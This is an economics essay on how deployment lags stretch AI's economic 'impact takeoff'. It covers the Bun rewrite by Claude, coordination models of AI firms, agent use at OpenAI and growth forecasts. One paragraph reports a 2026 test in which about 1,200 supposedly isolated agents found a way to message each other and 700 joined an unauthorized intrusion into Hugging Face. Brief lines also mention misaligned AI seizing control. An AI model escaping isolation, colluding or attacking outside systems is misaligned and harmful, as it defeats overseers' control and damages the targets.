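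If an AI as competent as the average person working alone (about 1.7) then arrives, everyone in the example keeps their job. But the coders' and writers' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90, because firms can run as many copies of the AI as they like and the extra output lowers prices.

Even AI that could do a whole job would need the unwritten knowledge that a new employee picks up from colleagues, and someone would have to answer for its decisions. Davidson expected workers to resist AI that could replace them, and people to be cautious about letting it make decisions even with strong evidence that it was safe. Resistance and caution could both be greater when a firm hands over a whole job than when it automates a few checks. Handing over whole jobs would save an insurer most of the work of redesigning its process, but much less of the work of deciding whether to trust the AI.

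### AI that does the reorganizing

AI can already do some of the technical work of reorganization very quickly. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated the whole of Bun, a program that developers use to run and build JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Users download Bun more than 22 million times a month, and until 2026 it consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig. Many of its crashes and memory leaks came from mistakes that Rust can catch before the program runs.

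Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns in the code. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide and worked out when the program should release each piece of memory. After a trial on three files, it started on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, and at least two others, which saw only the result, looked for reasons it would fail. More copies then fixed errors until the new program passed every test.

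Up to 64 copies worked at once. About two minutes into the first attempt, they began interfering with one another's unfinished work. Sumner had Claude forbid the commands responsible, and divided the copies into four groups, each with its own workspace. For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the output and corrected the instructions when something went wrong.

The AI would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, which puts the AI's cost at about $55,000 per year of an engineer's work. That cost leaves out Sumner's own time, and nobody has tested the estimate for human engineers. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a version of Claude that was not yet on sale.

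The new program seems to work well. The team has fixed the 19 known faults that the translation introduced, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. In July, Willison (2026) found signs that Anthropic was already using it in its coding tool on millions of devices.

Sumner says the team would never have done the rewrite by hand, because that would have meant a year without bug fixes or new features. AI removed nearly all of this adjustment cost. The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, concludes that programming languages no longer lock projects in as they used to. If insurers could replace their old claims systems as easily, they would also have less reason to wait for better AI before starting.

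But Bun was an unusually favorable case. It already had tests that made more than a million checks on each main type of computer. The tests were in a different language from the program, so they worked on the new version without changes. Claude could quickly test whether its code worked, and a mistake harmed nobody if the team found it before release. Sumner also wanted the new program to behave just like the old one, so users had nothing to learn and no departments had to agree on new rules.

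An insurer that reorganizes its claims work wants the new process to behave differently, and it rarely has a million checks to define the right result. AI could still read old emails, draft a description of the process and connect the claims system to the payment system. The following invented figures show how much this might help if the insurer has to take the steps in order:

| Step | Months without AI's help | Months with AI's help |
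|---|---|---|
| Record the current process | 4 | 1 |
| Connect or replace software | 8 | 0.25 |
| Agree on rules and responsibility | 4 | 4 |
| Test the new process on real claims | 6 | 6 |
| Retrain staff | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 12.25 |

AI does the software work 32 times as fast, about the same speedup as at Bun, but the whole project goes only about twice as fast. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the agreements and the testing would still take the insurer ten months.

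People may also have to judge whether the result is good. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes projects that Ethan Mollick, who writes about how people use AI, carried out with Claude Fable 5.2. AI reviewers and fact-checkers found errors and proposed fixes, but Mollick had to judge whether the work was too long, repetitive or unappealing. A new claims process could pass every test an insurer had thought of and still annoy its customers.

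### New firms built around AI

A new firm, such as a start-up insurer, has no old process to reorganize. Young American manufacturers adapted to AI better than old ones, and in French cotton spinning, new mills replaced the worst old ones. But the replacement of French mills took up to 40 years, and the American data do not show young firms taking over whole industries.

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how fast newcomers could take half of a market. A newcomer that starts with 0.1 percent needs nine years if it doubles its share every year, and a little under six if it triples it. A hundred such newcomers would start with 10 percent between them, and if they doubled their combined share every year, they would reach half in a little over two years.

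Customers may not move that quickly. If a tenth of the established insurers' remaining customers switch to newcomers each year, the established insurers still have half after six and a half years. Newcomers could speed this up with much lower prices, but some people will stay with a company they know, especially for something as important as insurance.

A new insurer also needs a license, enough money to pay claims and records on which to base its prices. AI can help it apply for the license but cannot make the regulator trust a company with no history. In other industries, newcomers need physical assets as well. Ford took about three years to bring its Willow Run bomber plant to high output, even with wartime government support, so a new carmaker is unlikely to get a large plant running in a few months just because AI designed it.

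A newcomer can avoid some of these obstacles by working for an established company. If an insurer already pays an outside firm to handle claims, a firm built around AI could take over the work when the contract expires. The new firm would not have to find policyholders or hold money to pay their claims, though it might still need a license to decide them. The insurer would get a reorganized process without reorganizing its own staff, but it would still have to give the new firm access to its files and check the results.

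### When AI can coordinate a firm

New firms could displace old ones much more suddenly if AI agents learned to work together in very large numbers. Imas and colleagues distinguish between *competence*, which is how well an agent does tasks such as coding, and *coordination*, which is how well it works with others. Their main example uses this formula:

output per member = *L* × *e*^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

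*L* is the firm's competence, *m* is the number of people and AI agents in it, and *c* is their average coordination score. The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. When *c* is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows, because members spend more effort keeping up with one another. Output per member is highest when the firm has 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 members:

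| Average coordination score | Most productive number of members |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If AI becomes ten times as competent, a firm of AI agents produces ten times as much, but its best size stays the same because competence does not appear in the formula for size.

AI crosses the first of two thresholds when it outperforms every person at every task. Production then becomes cheaper and the most valuable human skills change. In the example, people who are good at coordination earn more than coders and writers because they make teams of highly competent AI agents more productive. Firms of AI agents still work best with about seven members, so the industry remains made up of many small firms.

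AI crosses the second threshold when its coordination score exceeds 1. A firm of AI agents then produces more per agent as it grows, and in a very large market a single AI firm eventually does almost all the production. Human firms can survive in small markets, where an AI firm cannot sell enough to benefit fully from its size. Some human coordinators lose their jobs because AI can now work without their help.

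AI could then do most of the industry's work without thousands of insurers each having to reorganize first. The deployment lag would depend more on how quickly a few AI firms could win customers and get permission to operate.

Large job losses can come before the second threshold. In one example, AI's competence stays fixed while its coordination improves. When the coordination score reaches about 0.85, firms of only AI agents become cheaper than firms of only people, and the number of employed coders and writers drops from twelve to zero. In another, a firm that already uses both human workers and AI gradually replaces its coders and writers as AI becomes more competent.

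Because the drop is sudden, a small improvement in AI can have a large effect, but the model leaves out how long that effect would take. It assumes that a new set of firms can replace the old ones whenever this would leave every worker and consumer at least as well off, with compensation if necessary. In the model, licenses, loyal customers and the time needed to build a company do not slow the new firms down. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts.

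Research suggests that AI agents are still poor at coordination. In one 2025 study, teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and in another, adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39 to 70 percent. Those studies used models much weaker than today's, but in September 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI still attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents that could work on a problem for longer.

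The paper also describes a test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them took part in an unauthorized intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure because the agents had false beliefs about how the test would grade them and did not simply carry out their assigned tasks. But the test also suggests that large groups of agents can already act together, and that getting them to do so for a firm's purposes may be the harder problem. At Bun, for example, a person had to stop the copies of Claude from getting in one another's way.

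### Automating AI research first

AI companies have less to reorganize and fewer regulations to satisfy than insurers do, so Davidson expected them to use AI in their own research almost as soon as it was good enough. He thought that by the time AI could readily do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would have automated 20 to 40 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research and made that research progress 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

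Even so, AI companies adopt their own tools with some lag. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's staff kept using ChatGPT as their main AI tool for some months after it released Codex, its coding agent, and moved toward agents over the following year. That is still much faster than the five to seven years large American firms needed to get the full benefit of their computers, though changing tools may require less reorganization.

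By September 2026, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from agents for every day they worked themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A day of an agent's work may be worth less than a person's, so research did not necessarily go four times as fast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often the agents complete tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better AI may not explain the whole increase.

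Agents' success rates varied widely with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time when they wrote code for running finished models. Suppose a team splits its time equally between these two activities and hands both to agents. If failed attempts took none of the team's time, people would still have to do 48 percent of the work, and the team could go about twice as fast. Even if the agents monitored perfectly, people would still have to do about 38 percent of the work, all of it writing code for running models.

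Asked hypothetically in a survey, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the agents. METR's latest evaluations of public models suggest that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly, although they are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

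Agents do less well when nobody has defined the task. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* finds that the best agents still struggle with such research. The researchers call this finding tentative and plan to test newer models on a larger sample. They are known for their position on whether AI will rapidly improve itself, but recruited collaborators who do not all share it. If they are right, people still have to choose many of the questions, which could slow research even if agents run every experiment.

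Faster AI research would help a firm such as an insurer only indirectly, by bringing forward AI that can take over a whole job or do more of the reorganizing. It could also speed up other sciences, but unevenly. EconoTimes reports estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors that research output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics if AI did all the work that requires no physical activity. In chemistry and biology it would rise three- or fourfold, because physical work would limit the gains.

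Davidson suggests that an AI company might prefer to use its best AI mainly for research, improving its systems until further progress became difficult, and only then try to sell them widely. By then, the AI reaching other firms would be far more capable than people, and might be able to persuade regulators, honestly and with good reasons, to let it do more. Automation could then spread extremely fast.

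In 2023 he gave about a 15 percent chance to an extreme version of this late start. In that version, AI is still adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy, excluding its work in AI research, when it becomes capable of taking control from humanity. He thought this unlikely partly because AI companies need money and investors. Even if the leading companies kept their best systems for research, others could specialize in selling AI that was good enough for ordinary work.

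## How much longer takeoff becomes when deployment lags

Even if AI good enough for ordinary work goes on sale promptly, firms will start adopting it at different times and take different amounts of time to finish. A small model shows how an average lag of a few years can make the whole economy's takeoff much longer.

### A small model

Let *C* be the share of the economy's tasks that are automatable. It rises evenly from 20 to 100 percent in three years, roughly Davidson's guess for the capabilities takeoff. That guess covers only cognitive tasks, so the model in effect assumes that robots improve just as fast. Let *A* be the share of tasks that AI actually does. It starts at zero and grows at the rate

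d*A*/d*t* = (*C* − *A*)/*τ*

Firms continually close the gap between what AI could do (*C*) and what it does (*A*), and they close it more slowly when *τ* (tau) is larger. At the start, *C* is 20 percent and *A* is zero. If *τ* is five years, firms begin by automating 20/5, or 4 percent, of the economy's tasks a year.

In this model *τ* is also the average deployment lag. Many tasks wait less than that, but about 5 percent wait more than three times as long. Since an automatable task may still need up to a year of preparation, a *τ* of one year is close to the case where every firm starts as soon as it can.

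| Average lag *τ* | Share AI does in year 3, when it could do everything | Year AI does 20% | Year AI does 95% | Years from 20% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 74% | 0.9 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 3.5 years | 38% | 1.9 | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| 5 years | 29% | 2.3 | 16.3 | 13.9 |
| 10 years | 16% | 3.5 | 31.2 | 27.7 |

The model illustrates how lags add up and does not forecast anything, because nobody has measured *τ* for AI across an economy.

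### Why the last tasks take so long

After year 3, no more tasks become automatable, and firms close the same proportion of the remaining gap each year. With an average lag of 3.5 years, the gap halves every 2.4 years. AI's share of tasks takes 1.9 years to rise from 20 to 50 percent, 3.2 years to rise from 50 to 80 percent, and 4.9 years, about half of the impact takeoff, to rise from 80 to 95 percent.

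The impact takeoff has a long tail and lasts ten years because some insurers start at once while others wait a decade. If every task waited exactly 3.5 years, the takeoff would start late but last only 2.8 years.

The speed of the capabilities takeoff has little effect on the length of the impact takeoff. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives about a 25 percent chance that the capabilities takeoff takes less than a year and a 20 percent chance that it takes more than ten. With an average lag of 3.5 years, the impact takeoff lasts 9.7 years if the capabilities takeoff takes one year and 12.9 years if it takes ten, a difference of 3.2 years. Raising the average lag from 3.5 to 5 years lengthens the impact takeoff by more than 3.2 years.

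### From automation to growth

The economy's growth rate also depends on how much AI eventually adds to output. The table gives average yearly growth if output doubles, triples or rises tenfold over the whole transition.

| Length of the change | Output doubles | Output triples | Output rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (no lag) | 26% | 44% | 115% |
| 10 years (*τ* = 3.5) | 7% | 12% | 26% |
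| 14 years (*τ* = 5) | 5% | 8% | 18% |
| 28 years (*τ* = 10) | 2.5% | 4% | 9% |

An average lag of 3.5 years cuts growth from 115 percent a year to 26 percent, though the total gain is still tenfold. Even if the change took 28 years, growth would be about three times as fast as the world economy's historical average.

Growth varies widely around its average. If each additional percentage point of tasks raises output by the same percentage, the economy in the ten-year, tenfold case grows by 68 percent in its fastest 12 months and by 5 percent in its last 12. The slow final period then takes up much of the time but contributes little of the growth.

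Growth looks different if the tasks left to people limit total output. In Davidson's simplified economy, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*) when AI does a share *x* of the tasks. With a lag of 3.5 years, the share left to people shrinks by a quarter each year after year 3. The same number of people then have a third more time for each remaining task, so output grows by 33 percent a year until the end of the takeoff. This calculation assumes that people retrain immediately and leaves out machinery and land, but it shows that automating the last tasks could matter as much as automating the first.

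*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet that depends on growth in the fastest year. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others, who think explosive growth is reasonably likely, win if inflation-adjusted American GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year, by the end of 2033. Measuring from the peak excludes rebounds from recessions. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, who doubt that explosive growth will happen, have staked $240,000 against $60,000, so the odds imply a 20 percent chance of such a year.

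In the model, the doubters could lose the bet even if the long-run gain were modest. If output doubled over ten years, growth would average 7 percent a year but reach about 17 percent in the fastest 12 months. Growth would probably have a flatter peak in a real economy, since AI's abilities are unlikely to grow at a constant rate and then stop. A capabilities takeoff that began in 2033 would probably come too late for the bet's deadline.

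Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three main reasons to expect explosive growth: AI workers can multiply quickly, a growing AI workforce could restore increasing returns to scale (output growing more than proportionally to inputs), and rapid automation could produce a burst of output. A deployment lag weakens the third reason most because it spreads the burst over more years. It delays the other two effects without removing them. Erdil and Besiroglu examined the pace of automation as an objection and concluded that it did not decisively rule out explosive growth.

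Epoch AI found that growth in its GATE model may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Even with an average lag of ten years, AI would be doing 30 percent of tasks after about five years. But GATE has almost no deployment lag, so its economy is automating very quickly when it passes 30 percent. An economy that took longer to reach 30 percent would be growing more slowly at that point.

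### Changing the assumptions

Lags will differ across industries. Suppose half of all tasks are in software companies and similar businesses, where the average lag is one year, and half are in places like hospitals and schools, where it is six. The overall average is still 3.5 years, but the impact takeoff lasts 13.7 years instead of 9.9. It starts about half a year sooner because the fast industries deploy AI early, but it ends later because the slow ones take longer.

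Lags could also shrink as AI becomes more valuable. Under the square-root rule, a firm that stands to gain four times as much reorganizes in half the time. If AI that can do everything offers four times the gain of AI that can do some tasks, *τ* might fall from 3.5 to 1.75 years in year 3. The impact takeoff would then last 5.5 years. However, the rule covers only how long a firm takes to reorganize once it starts, and a larger gain may do less to speed up a regulator or a cautious board.

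AI may never take over some tasks. If people keep 10 percent of all tasks, AI never reaches 95 percent, and the impact takeoff, as Davidson defines it, never ends. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), the technical note for Coefficient Giving's growth calculator, gives several reasons this could happen. Machines may remain unable to do some work or too expensive for it, the law may forbid their use, and customers may want a human teacher or performer.

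In Latham-Proença's calculator, yearly growth reaches 18 percent if AI takes over everything people now do, 12.1 percent if it takes over three-quarters of it, and 7.7 percent if it takes over half. The 18 percent figure comes from an economic model in which society eventually invests 56 percent of its output, so it depends on much more than how fast AI is deployed.

### What forecasters expect

Davidson guesses that the impact takeoff will take about ten years, which corresponds to an average lag of 3.5 years. The guess is based partly on the resistance and caution Davidson expects AI to meet, and partly on history, since computers and the internet took decades to noticeably affect GDP growth. Ten years is much shorter than that, which allows for the part of those decades spent waiting for the technology to get better and cheaper.

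If AI does not pursue the aims people give it, Davidson expects the impact takeoff to be faster than the capabilities takeoff, because AI systems could seize control and override human decisions about where to use them.

Latham-Proença's central estimate is that automation takes 15 years from start to finish, and the calculator shows results for 5 to 30 years. AI research and software-heavy industries could change within a few years, while factories, power supply, regulation and reorganization might need roughly another decade. This estimate is closer to Davidson's view than it looks, because on the calculator's S-shaped curve AI goes from doing 20 percent of the tasks people do today to doing 95 percent in just under nine of those 15 years. Output rises a little less than fourfold over the whole period, so the tenfold column in the growth table is high by comparison.

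Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely. They agree with technologists that AI's abilities are exploding, but expect the economy to respond with "long and variable lags". They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, an economy would become ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

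They do not think economic theory rules this out, and they show that a standard textbook model can produce an explosion. In their view, however, double-digit growth requires five things at once:

- AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of shifting to things that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it.
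- AI must not cause cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value.
- Automated research has to make technology improve explosively.

Only the requirement that automation be fast concerns the deployment lag. The others mostly affect how much output eventually rises, or whether technology keeps improving. Someone who expected a lag of just 3.5 years could therefore still agree with Moll and Imas if they expected AI to double output rather than raise it tenfold. The model's 12 months of fast growth suggest that Moll and Imas's conclusion is more secure for average growth than for growth in each year.

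Many other economists give similar figures. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, reports that in 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated AI would add 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth, while Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek estimated 2.8 points. Conversable Economist (2026) reports that Charles Jones expects AI's effect on growth to be modest for a decade or two, even though its abilities keep improving very rapidly. People at AI companies tend to expect much more, and Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI.

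Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect even longer delays. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite the enormous effects of both. They expect adoption to trail what AI can do by decades in work where mistakes have serious consequences, because institutions, organizations and regulators can change only so fast. An average lag of ten years would make the impact takeoff about as long as they expect.

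But Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Some of the decades they expect may be spent building products, and that time would mostly count as part of Davidson's capabilities takeoff. Their argument is strongest for fields such as medicine. A company that uses AI to sort its invoices faces fewer of these limits, though it would still have to reorganize.

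Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that deployment lags will be very short. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he dismisses slow diffusion as an excuse for AI that can't yet do the work. Companies hire people all the time, he says, and an AI system as capable as a person would be easier to bring in. It could read a firm's messages and files in minutes, and the firm could copy a system that had already proved itself instead of risking a bad hire. Patel also cites the writer Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy right away.

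Patel gives the example of a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A company could train AI to recognize macrophages, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks like this one. Training AI separately for each task would cost more than it saved. Such tasks are not automatable by Davidson's definition, so their slow automation is not evidence of how long deployment lags. AI that learned on the job as a new employee does would make many of them automatable at once.

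This is a good reason not to read today's low use of AI as proof of a long lag, but a weaker reason to expect almost no lag later. An immigrant joins a workplace that already suits human workers, and an employer who hires one more person rarely has to decide what to do with the rest of the staff. An insurer that gives all its claims to AI has to decide what to do with its staff and who is responsible for a wrong refusal. If Patel is right that firms could take on AI as easily as new staff, *τ* might be about a year and the impact takeoff would last about four years.

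### What happens to AI research

A deployment lag need not slow AI research, because laboratories can use their own systems without waiting for insurers or hospitals. Davidson expects AI that far surpasses people within a year of AI that can do all cognitive work, which in the model would be by year 4. AI would then be doing 53 percent of the economy's tasks if the average lag were 3.5 years, but only 24 percent if it were ten years. A government that judged AI by its effect on GDP could badly underestimate what the newest systems could do.

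Slow deployment could still hold research back by reducing its funding. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, says that Anthropic and OpenAI used to depend on investors to cover their losses but increasingly pay for their growth from revenue. He says a megawatt of computing power costs roughly 10 to 15 million dollars, and Anthropic has earned as much as 50 million from one. Anthropic can spend the difference on training better AI, but it would have less to spend if customers were slow to adopt.

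AI companies could still earn substantial revenue from automating a small part of the economy. Davidson estimated that automating about 6 percent of cognitive tasks would be worth $3 trillion a year. In the model, AI does 6 percent of all tasks within 19 months even if the average lag is ten years. If AI companies kept a tenth of the value, they would earn around $300 billion a year.

Dylan Patel expects investment in AI infrastructure to reach about $2 trillion in 2027, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn only hundreds of billions. Other companies and lenders have to provide much of the rest, and they need to believe that customers will come. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026), Big Tech's trillion-dollar investment in AI may require productivity to nearly triple. When the gain arrives matters as much as its size,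 because at 10 percent interest, a dollar of profit ten years from now is worth 39 cents today, and one 28 years from now is worth 7 cents.

So far lenders have been patient. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, compared borrowers at the same large American banks from the beginning of 2023. Credit for investment grew about 6 percent more for firms in industries that supply the AI buildout than for other firms, although the suppliers' interest rates rose 0.4 percentage points more. These suppliers sell to AI companies and data centers, so they can do well for years before anyone knows whether AI's final users will benefit. If those users are slow to benefit, investors could lose confidence abruptly.

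Slow sales might even help research for a while. Dylan Patel estimates that AI companies have been using about 60 percent of their computing power for research and training and 40 percent to serve customers. If customers needed only half of that 40 percent, a company could give research a third more computing power without buying any chips, but it would have less revenue to buy the next generation of chips. Patel expects the companies to move computing power toward research anyway, because they stand to gain more from better AI than from current sales.

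Davidson's best guess is that effective compute has to grow 10,000-fold during the capabilities takeoff, or about 22-fold a year if that takes three years. If slow deployment weakened revenue and made investors nervous, and this cut growth to fivefold a year, the low end of what Davidson expected, the capabilities takeoff would take roughly 5.7 years. With an average deployment lag of 3.5 years, the impact takeoff would lengthen only from 9.9 to 10.8 years. Slow deployment could thus nearly double the time AI takes to learn the remaining tasks, but firms' delay in using what AI can already do would still account for most of the impact takeoff.
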